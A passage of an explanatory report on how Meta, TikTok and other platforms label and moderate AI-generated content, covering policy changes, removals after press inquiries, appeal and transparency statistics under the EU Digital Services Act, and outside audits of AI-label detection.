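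The August change also made the label about the person featured. An artist who posted AI-generated landscapes fitted the old description, "AI creator", but does not have an "AI-generated profile". According to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, the new label applies if the person featured "was generated or substantially created with AI", and people who use AI for photo editing or captions do not need it. This narrower rule should be easier to apply to a wholly invented model. It is harder to apply to a real woman who films herself and uses AI to replace her face, because reviewers would have to decide whether the result is "substantially created". Facebook adopted a matching label, "AI-generated Page", in December, as Harrison Dupré reported.

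None of these changes proves that Meta had misapplied the earlier policy. In June 2026, Instagram let AI personas choose whether to label their accounts, but by September an unlabeled persona could lose recommendations. Anyone comparing decisions from those two months would need the policy text from each date to avoid mistaking a rule change for inconsistent review. Conversely, readers could mistake the July 2024 rewording for a change in which photographs qualified for a label. A retouched photograph that qualified in June 2024 still qualified in August, although the new wording looked like a concession to photographers.

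### Real photographs labelled as AI

A photographer might use an AI feature in Adobe Photoshop or Lightroom to make a small adjustment, and the software could record the use of AI in the file's metadata. When the photographer uploaded the picture, Meta's systems read that record and added a "Made with AI" label. They did not need to work out how much of the picture had changed, so a small repair could produce the same label as a scene generated entirely by AI.

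The metadata in a retouched photo was correct, because the photographer had used an AI tool, but Meta wrongly inferred that AI had made the picture. Meta acknowledged in its case study that labels on minor edits had surprised many creators. Changing the label to "AI info" made it vaguer and therefore less inaccurate. Moving it to the menu made it less prominent, and most viewers of a retouched portrait did not need it.

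PetaPixel pointed out that the same system missed AI-generated images without a metadata tag, so a real photograph could get a label while a wholly synthetic image did not. Meta had treated these files consistently according to their metadata, but most viewers would want to know which image was synthetic, and the labels indicated the opposite.

Viewers seem to want a test based on whether an edit changes the meaning of content or deceives them, which software cannot easily judge. One theme of Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, a discussion of case studies that included Meta's, was that people care about such edits much more than about colour correction. The distinction was acknowledged to be hard to define, and a label based on it would need the kind of judgement that makes "materially deceiving" difficult to apply. Meta instead kept a mechanical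 test with a finer distinction, between content that AI generated and content that it only edited.

Whether an image was edited or generated is only a rough guide to whether it deceives people. If someone uses an AI tool to add a weapon to a real photograph of a protester, the picture counts as edited, and Meta could put its label in the menu. A harmless AI-generated picture of a bowl of fruit would be labeled on the post itself. The revision therefore corrected one error but risked hiding the label where some viewers would need it most. Partnership on AI (2024) identified both the difficulty of disclosing edits and the risk of "label fatigue", in which people stop noticing labels because they see too many.

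Meta's 2024 labels are the best-documented example of this mistake, but public complaints are a poor guide to how common it is on other platforms. YouTube creators can usually remove an automatic label themselves, so a wrong one may disappear in a minute without a public dispute. The same error is more likely to become a news story on a platform where appeals are slow.

Disputes over Instagram's profile label could be harder to resolve than disputes over a single photograph. A photographer can show the original file to prove that a scene was real, but a person whom Instagram wrongly classifies as synthetic has to prove that they exist, presumably to a company that already doubts their photographs. The person can appeal through Instagram's Account Status page, but Instagram did not explain what evidence would succeed in its announcement, as Net Influencer describes it.

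### Posts that came down after journalists asked

Both groups of reversals began with a decision Meta had announced or a label people could see. When a platform leaves a reported post up, outsiders usually know much less about why.

A clear recent example is Meta's handling of Facebook accounts that posted nearly photorealistic AI videos of coaches touching young female athletes inappropriately. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, found that Meta had left such videos up even when users reported them directly. Meta first said that the videos did not violate its standards, then reversed its decision when the news site *Futurism* followed up. The videos had not changed, and nothing suggests that Meta had rewritten its rules.

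TikTok has removed larger groups of accounts after similar contact. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, described accounts impersonating CNN, Telemundo and other news organisations in *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions*. The accounts had 5.5 million followers in total and stayed up until Indicator reported them to TikTok. Indicator had already written about fake Telemundo accounts in March, 88 accounts using AI avatars of real journalists in August, and more than 50 videos about the killing of Charlie Kirk in September. TikTok also took down many of those for breaking its policies on AI-generated content and harmful misinformation.

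TikTok therefore did not seem to doubt what its policies required. It needed somebody to find the accounts, and it repeatedly needed the same help with similar hoaxes. Indicator does not say whether ordinary users had reported the 101 accounts first, so TikTok may never have made an earlier decision about them. This makes the accounts weaker evidence of a reversal than the coaching videos.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) identified 11 accounts that posted racist AI-generated videos while running active TikTok Shop listings, which gave the platform a commercial connection to the accounts. One clip, with almost half a million views, showed soldiers on a beach firing out to sea at a dinghy. TikTok removed 23 videos after the journalists contacted it, and said three of the accounts had generated sales.

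Indicator also keeps a list of what happened after its investigations. Meta removed 107 accounts that had posted 8,000 AI-generated videos of supposed shop workers promoting fake gift cards. TikTok deleted 41 deepfake videos mocking the deaths of Kirk, Renée Good and Kobe Bryant, and added AI labels to others. TikTok's response shows that similar posts can get different outcomes even after an enquiry. The labelled videos may have been milder, but the list does not explain the difference. Because the list is a record of successes, it cannot show how often platforms ignore journalists.

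Platforms sometimes reverse individual decisions. In September, *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) reported that Facebook accounts were posting large numbers of AI-generated videos of violent child abuse. Meta removed one account that *Futurism* had shared with it during the reporting, but the account and its videos came back after publication. According to *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse* (Christian, 2026), a Meta spokesperson said "we're looking into this" when asked about the return, and the account later disappeared again. The spokesperson did not answer further questions about why it had returned. *Futurism* then sent Meta 19 more accounts with similar videos. Meta did not reply, and all 19 were still up more than 24 hours later.

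Meta had only a day to review the 19 accounts, and it may have acted later. But someone at Meta had already examined and removed the account that returned, so its return is hard to explain by a lack of review. Its owner may have won an appeal, or one team may have undone another's decision without knowing the reason for it. Either way, Meta reversed itself at least twice over that account in about a month.

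In another dispute, Meta kept to its decision and gave an understandable reason. The comedian Julia Jasunas reported an Instagram account that had copied one of her jokes down to the "ums". The account had 250,000 followers and apparently featured an AI-generated woman. According to Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *Wired*, Meta told her that this was not impersonation, because the account passed the joke off as its own rather than pretending to be her. *Wired* found eight comedians whose videos such accounts had copied, and every AI account it flagged stayed up.

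Meta's reading of "impersonation" is natural, even if the result seems unfair to Jasunas. Press attention did not change that reading, which suggests that journalists have most influence when a platform's own rules already support removal. However, by mid-October, about six weeks after Instagram had said it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI personas, most of the account's posts carried AI labels but the profile did not.

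The Malaysian news site Malaysiakini used TikTok's ordinary complaints system to report 22 accounts that allegedly shared sexualised AI-generated videos of children, according to Marketing-Interactive's *TikTok called out for lapses in AI content moderation*. Most journalists contact a platform's press office instead, which makes this investigation a useful comparison. Malaysiakini later also complained to Malaysia's communications regulator. By the end of the investigation, TikTok had banned five of the accounts, and seven were still publishing.

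| Who reported the accounts | What they reported | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 23 Instagram accounts using AI-generated women to promote a gambling site | 21 removed |
| Malaysiakini | 22 TikTok accounts, through the ordinary complaints system | 5 banned, 7 still active |
| *Futurism* | 19 Facebook accounts with AI videos of violence against children | All still up after 24 hours |
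| *Wired* | Instagram accounts copying comedians' jokes | All still up when *Wired* published |

These results come from different platforms, rules and periods, so they cannot establish how much a press contact affects enforcement, but they make it unlikely that platforms simply act on the worst material first. Instagram removed 91 per cent of the gambling accounts, while TikTok banned 23 per cent of accounts that were far more harmful, if Malaysiakini described them correctly.

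### What publicity does to equal treatment

When a platform removes a post after a journalist's question, the most charitable explanation is that no person had reviewed it before. This is plausible, since Meta's software closed many of the reports in the Oversight Board's cases without human review. Meta staff have also told the *Guardian* that the company's move towards automated moderation has been a "mess", according to Harrison Dupré, although Meta disputes this. But a specialist might have read a vague rule more strictly than the first reviewer did, or the company might have wanted to stop the bad publicity. The post comes down in every case, so the removal alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. A company could settle the question by publishing who or what made the original decision and which provision the second reviewer applied.

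Such removals can make treatment less equal even if each one is correct. Suppose 100 accounts post similar abusive videos and a platform leaves them all up. A journalist then finds ten of the videos, and the platform removes only those. It has treated those ten accounts differently from the other 90 just because a journalist happened to find their videos. A person depicted in one of the remaining videos doesn't benefit from the article unless the platform looks for similar material.

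When choosing examples, journalists favour accounts with many followers, victims whom readers recognise and videos shocking enough to justify a story, and they work in the languages they know. Meta's image bank had the same bias in 2024, when press coverage helped determine which explicit fake Meta would remove automatically.

People without such contacts have to rely on the normal system. Three news creators told Digiday, in *TikTok moderation has pushed some news creators to the limit*, that TikTok's moderation was inconsistent and that appeals within the app almost never worked. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that another AI system often handles appeals from people who lose their Meta accounts by mistake. Creators who can contact a reporter have another way to appeal. The inequality therefore affects people whom a platform has wrongly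 punished as well as those who want it to act against somebody else.

Platforms would still treat similar cases unevenly if they ignored journalists, because publicity is only one cause of uneven treatment. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 advertisements on Meta's platforms since February 2026 for sites that promised to undress people in photographs. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent and took no action against the other 1,616. For any two of these advertisements chosen at random, there is about a 24 per cent chance that Meta removed only one, although both promoted much the same service.

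Leaving an abusive video up because the platform missed similar ones would make little sense, so an account owner who complains of being singled out has a weak case if the removal was correct. The stronger complaint comes from the people whose reports the platform rejected before a journalist sent it the same evidence.

A platform could reduce the problem by treating a journalist's list as a sample. After removing ten accounts, it would search for others with the same footage or method, reopen user reports it had closed on similar posts, and record the reason for the removals so that another team did not restore an account by mistake. This would take more work than answering one email. A broad search could also wrongly remove many news reports or satirical posts that resembled the originals, so reviewers would have to check the matches.

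## What transparency reports and appeal statistics show

The Oversight Board and journalists choose which posts to examine, so their findings cannot show how platforms treat the rest. Platforms publish statistics covering millions of routine decisions, and European law has added more detailed records. But most of these figures are totals, which do not show whether two similar posts got the same decision.

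### Counts of AI labels

Over 29 days in October 2024, people saw Meta's AI Info label on more than 360 million items on Facebook, more than 330 million on Instagram and more than 730,000 on Threads, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). These figures exclude items whose label nobody viewed or tapped. The separate counts for Facebook posts, reels and stories add up to more than 470 million because Meta counted some items under two formats.

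Viewers tapped the label or otherwise acted on it about once for every 15,000 times it appeared on Facebook, and once for every 17,000 on Instagram. Meta did not report how often creators disputed a label or how often it agreed with them. Those figures would be more useful for judging consistency, and taps can't replace them because most people who tap a label are probably just curious.

The count covered only AI Info labels, not High Risk labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which summarises the company's enforcement reports, gives no count of any AI label, although the Board has asked for quarterly figures on High Risk labels. Without those figures, nobody outside Meta can tell how often its policy team applies High Risk labels.

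TikTok reports on its AI labels under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement. In the second half of 2025, about 32.5 million videos in the EU carried its label for AI-generated content, according to TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026). For the first half, TikTok (2025) counted 8.7 million videos labelled by their creators and about 5.5 million labelled automatically. The total more than doubled, but the later figure doesn't separate the two kinds of label. The total could have risen because creators disclosed more, TikTok's software detected more, or people posted more AI videos.

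The counts compared here are from Meta and TikTok. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among the platform companies that filed reports under the code in March 2026. Google, which owns YouTube, may publish figures that would allow a wider comparison. X, which left the code in 2023, is not listed but still has to publish transparency reports under EU law.

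### Why removal totals are hard to compare

TikTok removed 170,680 videos in the EU under its policy on edited and AI-generated media in the second half of 2025. It had reported fewer than 25,000 such removals for the first half, which it presented as a fall of 53 per cent. The sevenfold rise could mean that users posted far more prohibited fakes, that TikTok found more of them, or that it changed its policy or its way of counting.

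Percentages can be even more confusing. AI-generated and edited media accounted for 34.4 per cent of the videos TikTok removed worldwide between July and September 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. For the next three months, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 1.8 per cent. Anyone comparing the two figures would think these removals had fallen sharply.

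The 34.4 per cent and 1.8 per cent figures probably have different denominators. In its EU report, TikTok put AI-generated and edited media at 26 per cent of removals, which implies a total of about 655,000 videos. That is far fewer than the roughly 112 million items, including comments and advertisements, that TikTok removed in the EU over the same six months, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. The 26 per cent therefore seems to be a share of removals under a small group of related policies. The 34.4 per cent is probably the same kind of share, while the 1.8 per cent is probably a share of all removed videos.

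Statistics can also change because reviewers start to apply a rule differently. Meta estimates how common prohibited content is by having reviewers label samples of posts. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected labelling. If that is right, a change in how reviewers applied the rule raised the estimate by about half, even though nudity is easier to recognise than material deception.

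### The EU database of decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a record of individual decisions as well as totals. When a platform removes a post, demotes it or restricts it in certain other ways, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement identifies the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or platform rule that the post broke, and any use of automation. Article 24(5) also requires platforms to send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that earlier transparency reports summarised periods of six months or more and revealed little about particular decisions.

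*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Every platform met the legal requirements, but most left out important details that the form made optional. The researchers also found widespread inconsistencies within the data and between the database and the platforms' own transparency reports. They concluded that the data might be unreliable because platforms report on themselves, and that the form did not fully suit what platforms needed to report.

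Facebook and Instagram, for example, both described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, according to a review of earlier research in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Researchers therefore could not use the database to compare either platform's fully automated decisions with those made by people. Common reporting templates, which the EU has required since July 2025, may have corrected some of these faults.

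Researchers cannot reliably isolate synthetic media in the database. A platform can list the content type as "synthetic media", but it can also correctly list a fabricated clip as a video. Searching the explanations does not solve the problem. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) for one TikTok removal on 18 May 2026 gives the ground as misinformation, then lists several things TikTok prohibits, including hoaxes and "misleading AI-generated content (AIGC)", without specifying which applied.

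Ten minutes later, TikTok sent the European Commission another statement with the same explanation. A search for "AI-generated" would find both statements, even if one video was a deepfake and the other showed a person reading out a false rumour. The search would miss fakes that a platform removed as fraud or harassment without mentioning AI.

A more basic limitation for studying consistency is that platforms file a statement in the database when they restrict a post, but not when they decide to leave one alone. If a platform removes one copy of a fake and approves another, only the removal appears. The entries also don't include the posts themselves, so a researcher cannot check whether two removed videos were alike.

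### Complaints and outside dispute bodies

Under the Digital Services Act, users can first complain to a platform if it restricts their posts or rejects their reports. The platform must not rely solely on automation to decide the complaint. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged in this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than European or national law, so most complaints presumably concern how a platform interpreted its own rules.

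Users can also take the dispute to a certified dispute body, an independent organisation that reviews the decision more cheaply and quickly than a court. Platforms must take part in good faith but do not have to follow the result. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

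One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its staff check whether a decision was consistent with the platform's policies, taking human rights into account. It made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts.

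Users won 88 per cent of all cases but only 59 per cent of those in which somebody reviewed the content. The higher figure mainly measures how often platforms failed to cooperate. The same problem affects the Centre's figure for its first ten months, when it overturned "more than three-quarters" of decisions, because that figure also included default rulings, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

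The table covers only cases in which the Centre reviewed the content.

| Platform | Overturned when the platform had left a post up | Overturned when the platform had removed a post |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 71% of 770 | 47% of 167 |
| TikTok | 63% of 564 | 49% of 83 |
| Facebook | 55% of 599 | 55% of 341 |
| YouTube | 53% of 227 | Not given |

The platforms' ranking on dealing with reported posts, in which Instagram looks worst, depends on the kinds of dispute each platform attracted. In hate speech cases, the Centre overturned TikTok 83 per cent of the time and Instagram 74 per cent. In other cases about posts left up, the rates were about 41 per cent for TikTok and 63 per cent for Instagram. Hate speech made up a smaller proportion of TikTok's cases than of Instagram's, which lowered TikTok's overall rate.

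Overturn rates also vary widely between policy areas. When platforms had left posts up, the Centre overturned 80 per cent of 45 decisions about fraud and scams, 75 per cent of 183 about violence and crime, and 70 per cent of 1,433 about hate speech. It overturned 37 per cent of 79 decisions about harassment and bullying, and 31 per cent of 310 about misinformation. The lower rate for misinformation does not prove that platforms handle it more accurately. Meta, for example, removes only a few narrow classes of falsehood, so its policy often requires leaving a false post up.

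It also matters who complains. Three civil society groups that focus on hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up. Such groups know the policies well and presumably choose strong cases. They can expose many failures, but their success rate is a poor guide to how platforms handle ordinary reports.

The Centre has no separate category for AI-generated content, so its misinformation figures may include some fabricated war footage. Several common kinds of dispute about fakes are also missing from its figures. It does not accept cases about impersonation, so a complaint that an account used a cloned voice to impersonate somebody could fall outside its remit. It began accepting disputes about warning screens and demotion only in March 2026.

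It does describe one dispute about synthetic media. International Media Support, a non-profit that supports journalism, complained about a TikTok video in which a newsreader seemed to report that Russia was launching missiles at Ukraine. Someone had added an artificial voice and used AI to match the presenter's lips to it. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content by using a trusted news source to mislead people about a matter of public importance. TikTok had not acted on the decision by mid-April 2026, and the video was still online.

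IMS's *Reporting harmful content* says that platforms responded better to straightforward violations in Moldova than to disinformation about the war in Ukraine. This would fit the idea that decisions are more reliable when they need less judgement, but the two sets of complaints also differed in country and subject.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People choose which decisions to appeal, and they are more likely to challenge a mistake than a correct decision, so a 59 per cent overturn rate does not mean that platforms get most decisions wrong.

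Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 2 per cent of the removals are wrong. That makes 20,000 wrong decisions and 980,000 right ones. Users appeal 10 per cent of the wrong decisions, or 2,000, and 1 per cent of the right ones, or 9,800. If the platform reverses every wrong decision that is appealed and no right ones, it reverses 2,000 of the 11,800 appealed decisions. The overturn rate is then about 17 per cent, more than eight times the error rate.

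In general, if *e* is the error rate, *w* the share of wrong decisions that users appeal and *r* the share of right decisions that they appeal, then

overturn rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

A change in users' behaviour can therefore change the overturn rate even if the platform decides exactly as before. If a simpler appeal form led users to challenge half of the wrong removals, the overturn rate would rise to about 51 per cent. A platform with an error rate of 1 per cent, half that of the original platform, could still look worse. If its users appealed 40 per cent of its mistakes and 1 per cent of its correct decisions, its overturn rate would be about 29 per cent.

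Companies tend to publish measures that understate their mistakes. As data on "the accuracy of our moderation", TikTok (2026) reported that it reinstated fewer than 5 per cent of the videos it removed between October and December 2025. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), TikTok reinstated 6.3 million of the 188.3 million videos it removed between April and June 2026, or about 3.3 per cent. These figures leave out every mistaken removal that nobody successfully appealed.

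Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Mistakes look rare by this measure because most content never comes close to breaking a rule. The total was hundreds of billions of items, so Meta's claim would be true even if it had wrongly removed 100 million of them.

If users of the platform in the example had published 100 million posts, its record could be summarised in four ways.

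| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate | 2,000 of 11,800 appeals | 17% |
| Error rate | 20,000 of 1,000,000 removals | 2% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 2,000 of 1,000,000 removals | 0.2% |
| Content wrongly removed | 20,000 of 100 million posts | 0.02% |

The example also assumes that the second decision is always right. Under a standard such as "materially deceiving", a reversal may mean only that the second reviewer used a different threshold. All four measures exclude posts that the platform should have removed but left up.

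### Appeals against TikTok's AI removals

TikTok is unusual in publishing appeal figures for its policy on AI-generated and edited media. These are its EU results for the second half of 2025, with the last column calculated from the others.

| TikTok policy | Videos removed | Appeals | Reversed | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated and edited media | 170,680 | 37,409 | 32,783 | 87.6% | 19% |
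| Misinformation | 218,163 | 62,111 | 45,307 | 72.9% | 21% |
| Elections | 26,615 | 5,888 | 4,637 | 78.8% | 17% |

The figures set limits on TikTok's error rate, although the 87.6 per cent is not itself an error rate. If the reversals were correct and concerned the same videos as the removals, TikTok was wrong about at least 19 per cent of the videos it removed under the AI policy. The error rate could be as high as 97 per cent if every removal that nobody appealed was also wrong. The removals and appeals do not match exactly, because users have 180 days to appeal and some will have challenged removals from the previous half-year.

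Even the lower limit is high compared with TikTok's overall figure. The platform restored fewer than 5 per cent of the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, so its AI policy seems to produce a far higher rate of acknowledged mistakes than its rules in general. Removals under misinformation and election policies, which also depend heavily on context, have a similar problem.

TikTok has human moderators review appeals, and says it removes videos automatically only when a violation is clear-cut. It took down 92 per cent of the AI-policy videos before anyone watched them, so software probably made many of the first decisions. If so, many of the violations were less clear-cut than the software had rated them. If people made the first decisions, TikTok's first and second reviewers often disagreed. Some appeals may also have given moderators new facts, for example that a private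 person in an AI video had agreed to appear in it.

The overturn rate for appeals against AI removals was similar in the seven EU countries with more than 1,000 such appeals, ranging from 82 per cent in Poland to 91 per cent in Spain. For misinformation it varied much more, from 57 per cent of 8,645 appeals in Romania to 84 per cent of 7,543 in France. The similar AI rates suggest that the mistaken removals had a cause that affected the whole EU, such as a detection system or a shared instruction. The wider range for misinformation could reflect differences between national review teams, although the videos and the people appealing may have differed too.

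These appeals concern removals only. TikTok did not report how many creators contested an AI label, so nobody can calculate an overturn rate for its 32.5 million labelled videos. Meta did not report this either, and the omission became more important in December 2026, when creators began to lose reach for failing to label realistic AI content.

### Data that would test consistency

The most direct test would be for a platform to decide the same posts twice. It could take a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, and put the posts through its ordinary review again without revealing the first result. If it retested 2,000 posts and the two decisions differed for 10 per cent of them, the margin of error would be only about 1.3 percentage points either way. The platform would have to publish both the raw agreement rate and the number of posts restricted in each round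 so that readers could calculate kappa.

A purely random sample would contain few difficult posts, so the platform should also sample posts that its systems scored close to the threshold, and report those separately. Some of this information may already exist. TikTok says it reviews moderation cases and audits appeals as quality checks, but it doesn't publish agreement rates from them.

Platforms could also test consistency, without any extra reviewing, by comparing how they treated copies of the same file. For each widely shared fake, they could report how many copies their matching software found and how many they labelled, demoted, removed or left alone. Researchers could then calculate the share of pairs of copies that the platform treated alike. These figures would have shown Meta's uneven labelling of the Kurdish recording without an appeal to the Oversight Board.

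Either test would also need a few more details about each decision, including the exact provision applied, the version of the policy in force, whether software, a frontline reviewer or a specialist team decided, and the result of any appeal. Knowing who or what made each decision would help researchers find out whether software and people reached different decisions more often than two people did.

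Platforms could not publish intimate images or private posts for this purpose, but the Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request data that is not public. In October 2025, however, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission also provisionally found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the Act. If a poor appeals system discourages users from complaining, it also distorts the overturn rate.

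In such a study, identical copies of a fake are easy to treat as like cases, except when a post shares the copy to debunk it. Different videos are harder to match, though they may also be alike in every way that matters to the rule. Researchers would have to decide which posts counted as like cases before they saw the platform's decisions, and have several people make that judgement independently. If those people could not agree on which posts were alike, it would be hard to blame the platform's reviewers for treating them differently.

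## Audits of how reliably platforms label AI-made content

A platform can apply a rule about AI-generated media consistently only if it can tell which posts are AI-generated. Its own statistics can't measure how often it succeeds, because they leave out AI-generated posts that nobody identified. Outside auditors therefore make AI images and videos themselves, post them and check which ones get a label.

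### How a platform learns that AI made a file

The simplest way for platforms to identify AI-made content is to have people tick a box disclosing it when they post. This works for people who have no reason to hide their use of AI, but not for the page that posted the Haifa video.

The camera or software that makes a file also creates its Content Credentials. It writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. It then adds a hash of the content to the manifest and signs it. A certificate identifies the signer. When someone uploads the file, the platform recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the content or the statements since signing, and the platform can add a label if the manifest mentions AI. The statements could still be false, because the signature only proves who made them.

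Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A file without a manifest may be a genuine photograph, the output of a tool that never attaches one, or a screenshot of an AI image that had one. Some generators instead write a plain IPTC tag, which is unsigned and even easier to remove.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of slight pixel changes that the generator makes in an image. People cannot see the pattern, but a matching detector can test for it. Removing the image's metadata does not remove the watermark, but editing the image can weaken it. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detection tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping.

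Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence about an image's origin than not finding one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked images from X for SynthID, a Google watermark that OpenAI was then introducing. OpenAI's checker found it in none of 200 real images and in 36 of 200 AI-generated ones, mainly because OpenAI had not yet added it to most of them. Images from open-source models may never carry a watermark.

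Platforms also need access to each company's detector. Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the EU have required many AI companies to offer a public detector. Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies that month and found no dedicated public tool at seven of them. Only one of the available tools recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

A trained detector works without cooperation from the company that made the generator. Developers train a model on large numbers of real and AI-generated images to detect statistical differences between them. The model then gives each new image a score, and anything above a threshold, often 0.5, counts as AI-generated. Detectors tend to be less accurate on images from generators missing from their training data, heavily compressed files and real photographs with small AI edits. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication*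 (2026) gives a rough estimate that the company's own detectors could be about 95 per cent accurate, but only for known generators and when nobody is trying to fool them.

### Indicator's two audits

In October 2025, Indicator published an audit in which it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best with AI images, labelling 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

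For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

Whether a file got a label depended on the generator, the device used to upload it and the platform. IPTC, the news-industry body behind one of the metadata standards, attributed much of this variation to differences in the formats that generators used and platforms could read. OpenAI and Google used different versions of Content Credentials, while Meta AI used the IPTC tag. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but ignored the tag, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's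 more complex version of Content Credentials. Instagram seemed to read only the tag.

LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore got the same score by recognising different files. If tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta had each supplied a third of the test items, both platforms would have scored 67 per cent but agreed only on the OpenAI third. If a creator had posted the same images on both, only LinkedIn would have labelled a Google image, and only Pinterest would have labelled a Meta image.

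The effect of the upload device is harder to explain. Phones and computers may process files differently before sending them, and some of that processing could strip metadata. Whatever the cause, two people could post the same AI image on the same platform and get different results because one used a phone and the other a computer.

Both audits tested undisguised files. Someone trying to deceive people could remove the metadata first, so the platforms probably miss a larger share of malicious fakes. The audits also counted only missed labels, not labels wrongly applied to authentic content, so a platform that put an AI label on every upload would have scored 100 per cent.

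### A wider test in September 2026

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted all 17 files from new accounts on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight suitable videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent), although 15 of the 17 files contained AI markers that free tools could read.

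| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram may have started reading Content Credentials, since its rise is too large to be just chance and it labelled files from OpenAI and Google that carried them. But the two audits used different generators, and 17 files are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Other results got worse. YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September.

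Instagram, TikTok and X received the same 17 files but treated only six of them alike. All three labelled four files from Grok and Gemini, and all three missed an image from Kling AI and a video from Luma. Gemini was the only tool whose files all got a label on every platform.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, they found that the platforms had stripped most of the original metadata, though Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still recognise their own companies' files. If another user downloads such a post and uploads it to a second platform, that platform may have less information for identifying it as AI-made, which can make its labelling inconsistent.

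The researchers also looked for deepfakes in a sample of 500 posts already in circulation. Following EU guidance, they defined a deepfake roughly as realistic generated or altered content that could falsely seem authentic. Two annotators independently judged most of the posts, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.69 on the main questions, and then resolved their disagreements. Searches for topics such as war and floods turned up 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33 per cent) had a platform label. Deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

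The gap between 61 per cent in the upload test and 33 per cent here is consistent with some posters removing the markers, but it could also reflect older posts or tools that add no markers. Even if the 43 posts were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20 to 47 per cent. The annotators required clear visual signs of AI and probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had labelled five posts that the annotators marked as unclear or showing no sign of AI.

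### How detectors perform on real-world images

Stripped metadata would matter less if detectors could recognise AI images from their pixels. A detector's usefulness depends on two kinds of error: false negatives, which are AI images it passes as genuine, and false positives, which are genuine images it flags as AI.

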